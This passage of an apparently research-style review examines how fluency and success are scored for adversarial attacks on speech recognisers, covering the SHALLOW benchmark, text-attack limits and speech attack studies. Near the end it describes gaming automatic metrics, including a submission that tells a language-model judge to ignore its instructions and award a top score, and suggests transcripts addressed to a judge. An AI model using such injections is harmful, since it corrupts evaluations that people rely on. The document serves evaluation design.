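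| I went to the retirement party | I bent to the retirement party | 3 of 9 | 0.667 | 0.27 |
| He painted the fence | He destroyed the fence | 1 of 7 | 0.857 | 0.34 |
| They went to the beach for vacation | They stayed home for vacation | 1 of 11 | 0.909 | 0.36 |
| They joined us for dinner | They came over to eat with us | 0 of 12 | 1 | 0.40 |

In every row, structural divergence accounts for the whole score. The last transcript is a good paraphrase in faultless English, yet it has the worst score in the table. The first has the best, although it reverses what a patient said. (SHALLOW does catch that error elsewhere, with a semantic score of 0.61.)

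The penalty also depends on which word is wrong. Changing "the fence" to "a fence" would break only one link and give a score of 0.16, less than half the penalty for changing the verb.

The score therefore has much the same weakness as word error rate, which is the same for "no i about that" and "he knows about that" as transcripts of "never mind about that". If the parser links "about" to "that" in all three texts, each transcript and the reference have seven distinct links between them and share one, so both transcripts get a morphological score of 0.34. A grammar flag for "no i about that" would raise its score only to 0.40, the same as for the faultless paraphrase about dinner.

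### Errors that LanguageTool seems to have missed

Koudounas and colleagues' main example of a morphological error, "They sings together every mornings" for "They sing together every morning", has a published score of 0.40. Every link in the reference involves "sing" or "morning", so changing both words leaves the two sentences with no links in common, and structural divergence alone gives 0.40. A single grammar flag would have raised the score to 0.45. Apparently, either LanguageTool flagged neither "they sings" nor "every mornings", or the program did not count the flags.

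An example in the paper's appendix supports this calculation and gives the component scores. "He paints walls redly", for "He painted the wall red", has a divergence of 1.00, no errors of any kind and a score of 0.40. "They rided horses quickierly" has two flagged errors in four words, which makes GE 0.20 and the total 0.52.

"Rided" and "quickierly" are not words, which suggests that the checker was mostly detecting misspellings. Similarly, "She fix broken lens with dragon spark" scores 0.40, so the wrong verb form in "she fix" evidently did not add to the score.

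Misspellings also seem to have a higher weight than the formula specifies. When MMS, an encoder-only recogniser, output "le azil ortas ci wol amfkesi", the score was 0.64. Flagging all six words with a weight of 0.4 gives that score, whereas the stated spelling weight of 0.3 would give 0.58.

Some flags are for correct words. Four recognisers wrote "jeremiah" correctly in otherwise faulty transcripts of "jeremiah he turnt up too". All four scores match a divergence of 1 plus one flag, which was most likely raised because the name had no capital letter. A lower-case "i" does not seem to count, since the score for "i can rotate my neck" cannot include a flag.

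### Inventions, loops and gibberish

Once a transcript has no links in common with the reference, its divergence cannot get any worse. Its score is then 0.40 plus a small amount for any flags. These examples from natural speech show what this means for different kinds of failure:

| What the speaker said | Transcript | Morphological score |
|---|---|---|
| o my god | i am sorry i did not catch that could you repeat it | 0.40 |
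| because we are because we are learning about | because we have been because we have been … | 0.40 |
| then what does she want with you | le azil ortas ci wol amfkesi | 0.64 |

The first two transcripts come from SALMONN, a recogniser built around a language model. One is a fluent reply that nobody spoke and the other is a long loop of repeated text. They have the same score, and only the gibberish has a noticeably different one.

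Averages can reveal gibberish too. On GLOBE-v2, a test set of accented English, HuBERT had a word error rate of 96% and an average morphological score of 0.53. Divergence can account for at most 0.40 of that score, so at least 0.13 must come from LanguageTool, which requires at least one flag for every two words. SALMONN's average on a set of TED talks was lower, at 0.40, although its word error rate was 591%. One of its TED transcripts begins by thanking listeners for tuning in to a radio show.

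This comparison works only because both recognisers had such high error rates. At lower error rates, either component could cause a difference in the score, and the published averages do not separate the two.

The LanguageTool component, GE, would be more useful on its own for attacked transcripts. An attack that replaces the whole sentence pushes divergence close to 1, whether or not the new text is fluent. GE avoids this problem because it depends only on the transcript, but it still misses any errors that LanguageTool misses.

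### The synthetic validation set

Koudounas and colleagues made 1,050 pairs, each with a reference and a faulty transcript, to check that each score responds to the right kind of error. They wrote short reference sentences, had GPT-4o introduce particular kinds of error, and reviewed every pair by hand.

| Kind of change | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Invented words | 150 |
| Words that sound similar | 150 |
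| Grammatical errors | 150 |
| Change of meaning in one word | 150 |
| Change of meaning in the whole sentence | 150 |
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | 150 |
| Several kinds of error at once | 150 |

The morphological score was highest for the pairs with grammatical errors, as intended, but the plots that show this leave out the paraphrases and the mixed errors. The paraphrases are the hardest test because they are fluent but share little structure with the reference. The only paraphrase printed scores 0.40, the same as the ungrammatical "They sings together every mornings".

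A high score for an ungrammatical transcript also does not show that the benchmark detected the error. Changing "sing" to "sings" breaks every link to the verb, so divergence rises even if LanguageTool detects nothing. Divergence would also rise if the reference wrongly had "sings" and the transcript corrected it to "sing".

The synthetic pairs show that the scores can vary independently. The morphological score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with word error rate and only 0.13 with the semantic score. The lexical score had a rank correlation of 0.98 with word error rate, so it added little information beyond that measure.

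The scores have not been tested against people's sense of how serious an error is. Koudounas and colleagues say that preliminary experiments linked their weighting of the semantic score to human judgements, but the appendix they cite reports no human ratings of severity. Koudounas's doctoral thesis, *Toward Robust, Responsible and Trustworthy Speech Foundation Models* (2025), which includes the benchmark, leaves the comparison with human perception to future work.

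### Correlations at higher error rates

SHALLOW tests recognisers on natural speech, not attacked speech. Koudounas and colleagues ran 12 recognisers on about 71,000 English recordings from ten test sets. The recordings include audiobooks, noisy dinner parties, children talking to a virtual tutor, and interviews with speakers of African American English.

They then calculated rank correlations between the four scores at five levels of word error rate:

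| Pair of scores | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical and morphological | 0.90 | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Lexical and semantic | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.15 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| Lexical and phonetic | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Phonetic and morphological | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Phonetic and semantic | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Morphological and semantic | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

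Koudounas and colleagues conclude that different kinds of error "decouple" as recognition gets worse. For instance, a recogniser might produce grammatical sentences that make no sense, or keep the meaning while garbling the form. This would matter for attacked audio, where error rates are often high.

However, the morphological score cannot support the first half of that explanation. A grammatical sentence unrelated to the speech scores about 0.40, so a low score means the transcript kept much of the reference's structure, not that it is fluent.

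It is also unclear what data the correlations were calculated on. For a related set of correlations with word error rate, the paper describes the levels as upper limits on the average error rate of each combination of recogniser and test set. The published averages rule this out for the correlations between the lexical and morphological scores, because the two averages clearly rise together, even at high error rates. Of the 120 combinations, all those with a lexical score below 0.03 have a morphological score below 0.12, and all those with a lexical score above 0.10 have a morphological score above 0.14. The negative correlations more likely come from individual transcripts grouped by word error rate.

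If so, how the scores are constructed could explain much of the change. The morphological score can rise only a little once divergence reaches 1, so the remaining variation comes largely from LanguageTool's flags. The lexical score depends on the type of error as well as the number. At a word error rate of 100%, a transcript with every word replaced has a lexical score of 0.30, while one with almost every word deleted scores about 0.20.

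The scores are also divided by different lengths. Suppose a recogniser gets all five words of a sentence wrong, and one of the wrong words is a non-word that LanguageTool flags. The lexical score is 0.30 and the morphological score is 0.448. If the recogniser then adds five ordinary words, the lexical score rises to 0.55, but the morphological score falls to 0.424 because the same flag is now divided by ten words instead of five.

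Across a wide range of recordings, all four scores tend to rise as recognition gets worse. Selecting transcripts with similar overall error rates would remove much of this shared variation and weaken the correlations further.

The kinds of error may still decouple. Publishing separate correlations for structural divergence and LanguageTool's error rate would help settle the question.

### Later use of the semantic score

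At least one later study used SHALLOW without its grammar score. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) needed thousands of labelled transcripts to train a detector that uses a recogniser's internal workings to identify hallucinations. They labelled a transcript as a hallucination if its word error rate plus its semantic score exceeded 0.7. Because their recordings were in four languages, they replaced SHALLOW's English language models with multilingual ones.

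Waldendorf and colleagues chose the limit using 1,950 English and German transcripts that people had checked, of which 142 contained hallucinations. People had judged about 98% of the transcripts that the rule flagged to be hallucinations, but the rule found only 44% of the hallucinations. They accepted this because they wanted reliable training examples. They did not have people check the rule's labels for the rest of the data.

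The rule can catch a missing "not", which Frieske and Shi's thresholds tend to miss. With SHALLOW's original scores, "I can rotate my neck" would get 0.17 + 0.61 = 0.78 and count as a hallucination. But in a 20-word sentence, the same omission would add only 0.05 for word error rate, and the total could fall below the limit.

Waldendorf and colleagues define a hallucination as fluent but fabricated, yet their rule does not measure fluency. It counts any transcript with a word error rate above 70% as a hallucination, including gibberish and the harmless paraphrase "They came over to eat with us". This may matter little for recognisers that nearly always produce fluent text. On attacked audio, however, the rule would give the same label to a convincing false sentence and a string of non-words.

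## How a fluency requirement changes attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's definition of success. If the definition ignores fluency, gibberish counts the same as a convincing false sentence. Researchers have measured how far success rates fall for attacks on text classifiers when the altered text must also read well, but they have hardly begun to do so for attacks on speech recognisers.

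### Stricter limits in text attacks

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an altered text should count as a success only if it misleads the classifier and meets limits that depend on the attacker's situation. The text may have to keep its meaning, contain no new grammatical errors, stay close to the original in spelling, or look unaltered to a reader.

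Morris and colleagues checked two attacks that swap in synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, "a" or "an" appeared before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions, as in "a grates, lanky flick". People also rated whether the meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum.

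Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with stricter limits. A replacement word needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler, and the whole sentence needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original sentence. They chose both values using human ratings. The replacement also could not introduce any new errors detected by LanguageTool. To see which limit mattered most, they removed each one in turn.

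| Texts | TextFooler's success (%) | All stricter limits (%) | Without the grammar check (%) | Without the sentence limit (%) | Without the word limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 87.1 |
| Business reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 22.9 | 74.6 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 31.2 | 69.8 |
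| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 44.4 | 82.7 |

Success fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, but grammar alone cannot explain the drop. Removing the grammar check raised success by less than two percentage points, while removing the word limit restored most of it. (The last column somewhat overstates the effect, because it drops the word limit altogether instead of returning to TextFooler's looser one.)

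A grammar requirement could lower success rates more without the similarity limits. Those limits had already ruled out most replacements, probably including most of the ungrammatical ones, so the checker had little left to reject. Morris and colleagues did not test a grammar check on its own, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. LanguageTool found new errors in 52.8% of TextFooler's altered long film reviews. If reviews with new errors no longer counted as successes, the success rate would fall from 85% to about 40%. For one-sentence reviews, 28.3% of which had new errors, it would fall from 87% to about 62%. A search that avoided errors from the start would probably do better than these estimates, because it could try other words.

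The definition of success can also change which attack looks stronger. TextFooler reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, but under looser limits. When Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both searches on one-sentence reviews, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

These numbers do not apply to speech. The limits that lowered TextFooler's success rate the most were meant to preserve meaning, which an untargeted attack on a recogniser is designed to destroy. A fluency requirement alone might therefore lower a speech attack's success rate by much less than 70 points. The size of the drop would also depend on the recogniser, since a decoder tends to keep the output fluent whatever the attacker does.

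### What counts as success in speech attacks

Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, introduce an attack called GATAS and test it on Whisper-tiny with 100 short sentences. The search is guided partly by how many of the speaker's content words survive:

overlap = |W(reference) ∩ W(transcript)| / |W(reference)|

W is the set of words left in a text after a program removes function words such as "the" and "on" and reduces the rest to their basic forms, so "costs" becomes "cost". The search stops early if the overlap is 0.5 or less and the audio still sounds close enough to the original.

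The reported 98% success rate uses a much looser definition, which counts any change in the transcript as a success. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues acknowledge that a search can run out of time without reaching its limits and still count as a success. The 98% therefore does not mean that GATAS removed half of the content words in 98 out of 100 sentences.

Three rival attacks had success rates of 99% or 100% by the same definition, but they changed the transcripts by very different amounts. On a measure of how many characters changed, GATAS scored 0.047, and the other three scored 0.157, 0.191 and 0.695. If this is an ordinary character error rate, GATAS changed about two letters in a 40-letter sentence, and the attack that scored 0.695 changed more than two thirds of the text.

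Wilbrand Peña and colleagues do not score the fluency of the transcripts. They describe one kind of failure as syntactically valid but different in meaning, and give the example "The people who was there were the sunrobes" in place of "The boy was there when the sun rose". In that example, "was" does not agree with its subject and "sunrobes" is not a word, so a fluency score would have been a useful check on the description. Ten people rated the audio rather than the transcripts, as did the 20 participants in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

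Content-word overlap cannot replace a fluency score. "This is a grand Caesar for Heiks on the road" keeps two of the four content words in "This is a grand season for hikes on the road", so its overlap is 0.5. A natural sentence that kept the same two words would get the same score. Overlap can also miss a reversal of meaning. Lists of function words often include "not", and if the program removes "not", "I am worried about the price" has a perfect overlap with "I am not worried about the price".

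Xie and colleagues, whose attack disturbs speech as someone is speaking, measure success only by word error rate and figures derived from it. They state that no language model judged the output. The success rate depends heavily on how large an increase in error rate counts as success. In the strongest version of the attack, the error rate rose by at least 10 percentage points for 76.5% of recordings, but by at least 100 points for only 14.6%.

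Changing the threshold can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Xie and colleagues trained one version of their attack on audiobooks and another on volunteers' recordings, then tested both on the same 1,531 audiobook clips. With a threshold of 10 points, the audiobook version had the higher success rate, 77.0% compared with 66.5%. With a threshold of 100 points, its success rate was slightly lower, 8.4% compared with 9.5%.

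A transcript with a higher error rate can be more fluent. Zhang and colleagues print transcripts of one 25-word sentence, about enjoying a snack, from several recognisers and attacks. One with an error rate of 44% includes the words "a wind is approach than when one gives me a snack". Another has an error rate of 116% but consists of ordinary phrases such as "i do not think it is going to be fun". If an attack needed an error rate of at least 50% to succeed, only the more fluent transcript would count, and an upper limit on errors, meant to exclude gibberish, would exclude the fluent transcript before the garbled one.

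Other recent attacks measure damage in similar ways. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports increases of up to 97 percentage points in Whisper's word error rate. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) tries to suppress all or part of the transcript. When it suppresses the whole transcript, there is no text to score for fluency.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MORE*, measure both errors and transcript length, because they want the recogniser to waste time producing long, repetitive text. Two earlier attacks on Whisper's large model had almost the same word error rate, 33.3% and 34.2%, but one left transcripts at their normal average length of about 22 and the other stretched them to 80, a difference that the error rate alone would not show. These figures are hard to reconcile, since extra words normally count as errors. Perhaps the error rate was capped, or much of the extra output was symbols that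 the scoring program ignores.

### The closest measurements in speech

Few attack studies grade the fluency of a recogniser's transcripts, and none of the speech-attack studies above does. The nearest equivalent is *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for audio-language models, which answer spoken questions. GPT-4o scores their answers from 1 to 5 for "linguistic robustness", which covers grammar, continuity and logical flow. The attacks include reworded questions, background noise, a mismatched tone of voice and sounds outside the range of human hearing.

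The scores suggest that the language of an answer can remain good even when an attack makes the answer less relevant. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, scored 4.45 for relevance without an attack and 2.70 when the researchers added ultrasound, but its linguistic score under ultrasound was still 4.78.

This is weak evidence about fluency for several reasons. Yang and colleagues give no linguistic score for answers to unattacked audio, so readers can't tell whether 4.78 is a drop. Five people rated the answers for relevance but not for language. The instructions also require a linguistic score of 1 whenever the model's answer to the unattacked question was irrelevant, even if its answer under attack is grammatical. This could explain some of the low linguistic scores of weaker models, such as SpeechGPT's 1.89 under industrial noise. Most importantly, the scored texts are answers rather than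 transcripts, so they can be fluent even when the model misheard the question.

*You Are the Trigger*, in which the attacker tampers with the recogniser's training, gives some idea of how much a more demanding goal lowers the success rate. With the same target speaker and budget, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time when the goal was to suppress the transcript and 35.0% when it was to rewrite the meaning. An untampered recogniser scored 3.4% on the rewriting test by accident. The measure covers only the words that the attack was supposed to change, so even the 35.0% may include sentences that no reader would accept. The gap also reflects how much harder it is to place particular words than to remove all of them, so it does not measure the effect of a fluency requirement alone.

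### Targeted attacks that succeed

In a targeted attack, the definition of success often determines how fluent a successful transcript is. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the transcript matches the attacker's text perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2018, so every successful transcript is exactly as fluent as the phrase the attacker chose. "Open the front door" would get a better fluency score than four random words, even if the two perturbations worked equally well.

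Fluency scores are more informative about failed attempts. The over-the-air experiments played each attack through a loudspeaker ten times and averaged the results. A playback that misses the target by one word may produce a different sentence or nonsense. An evaluator could score these near misses and subtract the target phrase's score. A large difference would mean that the attack tends to produce gibberish when it narrowly misses, which a reader is more likely to notice.

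### Five outputs for one sentence

The table below applies the main measures to five invented transcripts of "a pound of sugar costs more than eggs", one of the sentences used to test GATAS. The word error rates and overlaps are computed. The other entries are expectations based on each score's known behaviour, except in the last row, where the perplexity and the number of grammar errors follow from the definitions. The grammar checker's rules for capitals and punctuation are switched off.

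| Kind of output | Transcript | WER (%), computed | Overlap, computed | Perplexity, expected | Grammar errors, expected | Judge's rating (1 to 5), expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and false | a pound of butter costs less than cheese | 37.5 | 0.50 | close to the reference's | 0 | 5 |
| Near-homophone | a pound of sugar costs more than legs | 12.5 | 0.75 | somewhat higher | 0 | 4 or 5 |
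| Word salad | a pound of under costs blue than seldom | 37.5 | 0.50 | highest | 0 to 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Loop | a pound of a pound of a pound of a pound of | 112.5 | 0.25 | lowest | 0 to 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Empty | (no words) | 100 | 0 | undefined | 0 | depends on the prompt |

Neither word error rate nor overlap separates the false sentence about butter from the word salad. Perplexity should separate them, but it is likely to give the loop a good score because repeated words are easy to predict. The grammar checker may find no errors in any of the five transcripts. A judge is the most likely to rate them as a reader would, although it needs an explicit rule for empty transcripts.

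Suppose that these five transcripts were the results of an attack, and that the recogniser had transcribed the unaltered recording perfectly. The success rate would depend entirely on the definition:

| Definition of success | Transcripts that meet it | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | all five | 100 |
| Overlap of 0.5 or less | all but the near-homophone | 80 |
| WER of at least 100% | loop, empty | 40 |
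| Any change, and a judge's rating of at least 4 | fluent and false, near-homophone | 40 |
| Overlap of 0.5 or less, and a judge's rating of at least 4 | fluent and false | 20 |

The two definitions that give a 40% success rate count entirely different transcripts as successes, so an attack that mostly produced loops would do well under one definition and fail completely under the other.

### Optimising an attack against the score

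An attacker who wanted fluent errors could, for example, search for transcripts with both a high word error rate and a low perplexity. Low perplexity would then no longer be good evidence of fluency, because the search would also exploit flaws in the score. In the five-output table, the loop has the highest error rate and probably the lowest perplexity, so this search would select it over the convincing sentence about butter. If the search used a grammar checker instead of perplexity, few transcripts would score better than the empty one, which misses every word and contains no grammatical errors to flag.

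Loops are a realistic outcome. Gao and colleagues produce them on purpose by doubling the recogniser's current output, adjusting the audio until the recogniser outputs the longer version, and repeating the process.

Research on grammar correction has more direct evidence. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes ways to get high scores from automatic measures without doing the task. One measure, SOME, gives grammar a weight of 0.55, fluency 0.43 and preservation of meaning only 0.02. The attack on SOME scores 1,157,370 corrected sentences for grammar and fluency, then submits the best one as the correction of every input. The attack on a perplexity-based measure looks for replacements that lower the perplexity and earn a score of 1. The attack on a language model used as a judge submits a sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions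 and award a 5.

Similar tricks could work on speech. A targeted attacker could try to make every recording transcribe as the same high-scoring sentence, or as a sentence addressed to the judge. Reading a few transcripts would expose either trick, but an average score would not.

A search can also inflate a fluency score by trying many candidates, even if it isn't designed to exploit the score's errors. GATAS tested about 5,000 versions of each recording on average. If a fluency score wrongly accepted one garbled transcript in 100, and all 5,000 were garbled, about 50 would pass. The search would report one of these as a fluent success. A second score with unrelated faults would accept that transcript only about 1% of the time, so the score used for grading should differ from the one used in the search.

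Morris and colleagues' experiment has a mild form of this problem, because it used LanguageTool both to reject altered texts with new grammatical errors and to count the errors that remained. The share of altered texts with new errors therefore had to fall to 0% on every dataset, which does not show that the texts were grammatical. The human ratings are better evidence of improvement. For one-sentence reviews, agreement that the meaning had survived rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and people's accuracy at telling altered reviews from real ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither question was about grammar, however, so the checker's effect on grammar as people perceive it is still unknown.

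### Designing a sound test

A fair test would compare the fluency of the recogniser's transcript of each recording before and after the attack. Otherwise, the recogniser's ordinary mistakes would count as damage from the attack. Before the attack, the recogniser that Xie and colleagues targeted had a word error rate of about 2% on audiobooks but 26% on volunteers' recordings, so many of its transcripts of the volunteers may already have read badly.

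It would also help to compare the attack with ordinary noise loud enough to cause as many errors. Noise of the same power as the attack is too weak, since white noise changed the error rate by no more than 0.2 points in Xie and colleagues' study. If the attacked transcripts were more fluent than the noisy ones, the attack would probably be responsible for the difference.

The evaluator should test the fluency score before relying on it. Two kinds of control are easy to make from the clean transcripts:

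- **Shuffled transcripts** contain the same words in random order. Their length and vocabulary stay the same, so a drop in the score must come from the order of the words. Content-word overlap fails this test completely, because it stays at 1.
- **Looped transcripts** repeat the last few words until the text is as long as a typical attacked transcript. Perplexity is likely to fail this test, in which case the evaluator needs a repetition measure as well.

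If a score is as high for either control as for the clean transcripts, it cannot show that an attack produces fluent text. The controls also give the results a scale. For example, a fall of 0.5 in a judge's rating is clearly small if shuffling the words lowers the rating by 3.

The final fluency score should come from a program that was not used in the search, preferably one of a different kind. If the search used GPT-2 perplexity, a judge combined with a count of repeated phrases would be a better choice. Switching to another language model would not help much, since it would also give repetitive text good scores.

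An average should not be the only result reported, because it can hide large differences between recordings. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack had a word error rate of 35.6% over all words but 49.6% when they averaged the rates of individual recordings. The two figures differ because the disturbance lasted three seconds, which covers much of a short recording. The median error rate was 93.3% for recordings of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones. Xie and colleagues also plot the share of recordings whose error rate rose by at least each possible amount, so readers can apply their own threshold. A drop in fluency could be plotted the same way. Empty transcripts need a separate count, because if a program skips them when it averages perplexity, an attack that makes the recogniser output nothing would look harmless or even beneficial.

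An evaluator has to count the transcripts that are both wrong and fluent directly, because their share can't be calculated from separate error and fluency rates. If an attack makes 80% of transcripts wrong and 50% of all transcripts are fluent, the share that are both could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

Finally, people should read a random sample of clean and attacked transcripts, mixed together and unlabelled. They should see each transcript alone, as a real reader would, and say whether it reads normally and whether they would check the recording. Researchers can also use their answers to set the cut-off for the automatic score, much as Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose their similarity limits. For a share near one half, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points with 50 transcripts and about 7 with 200.
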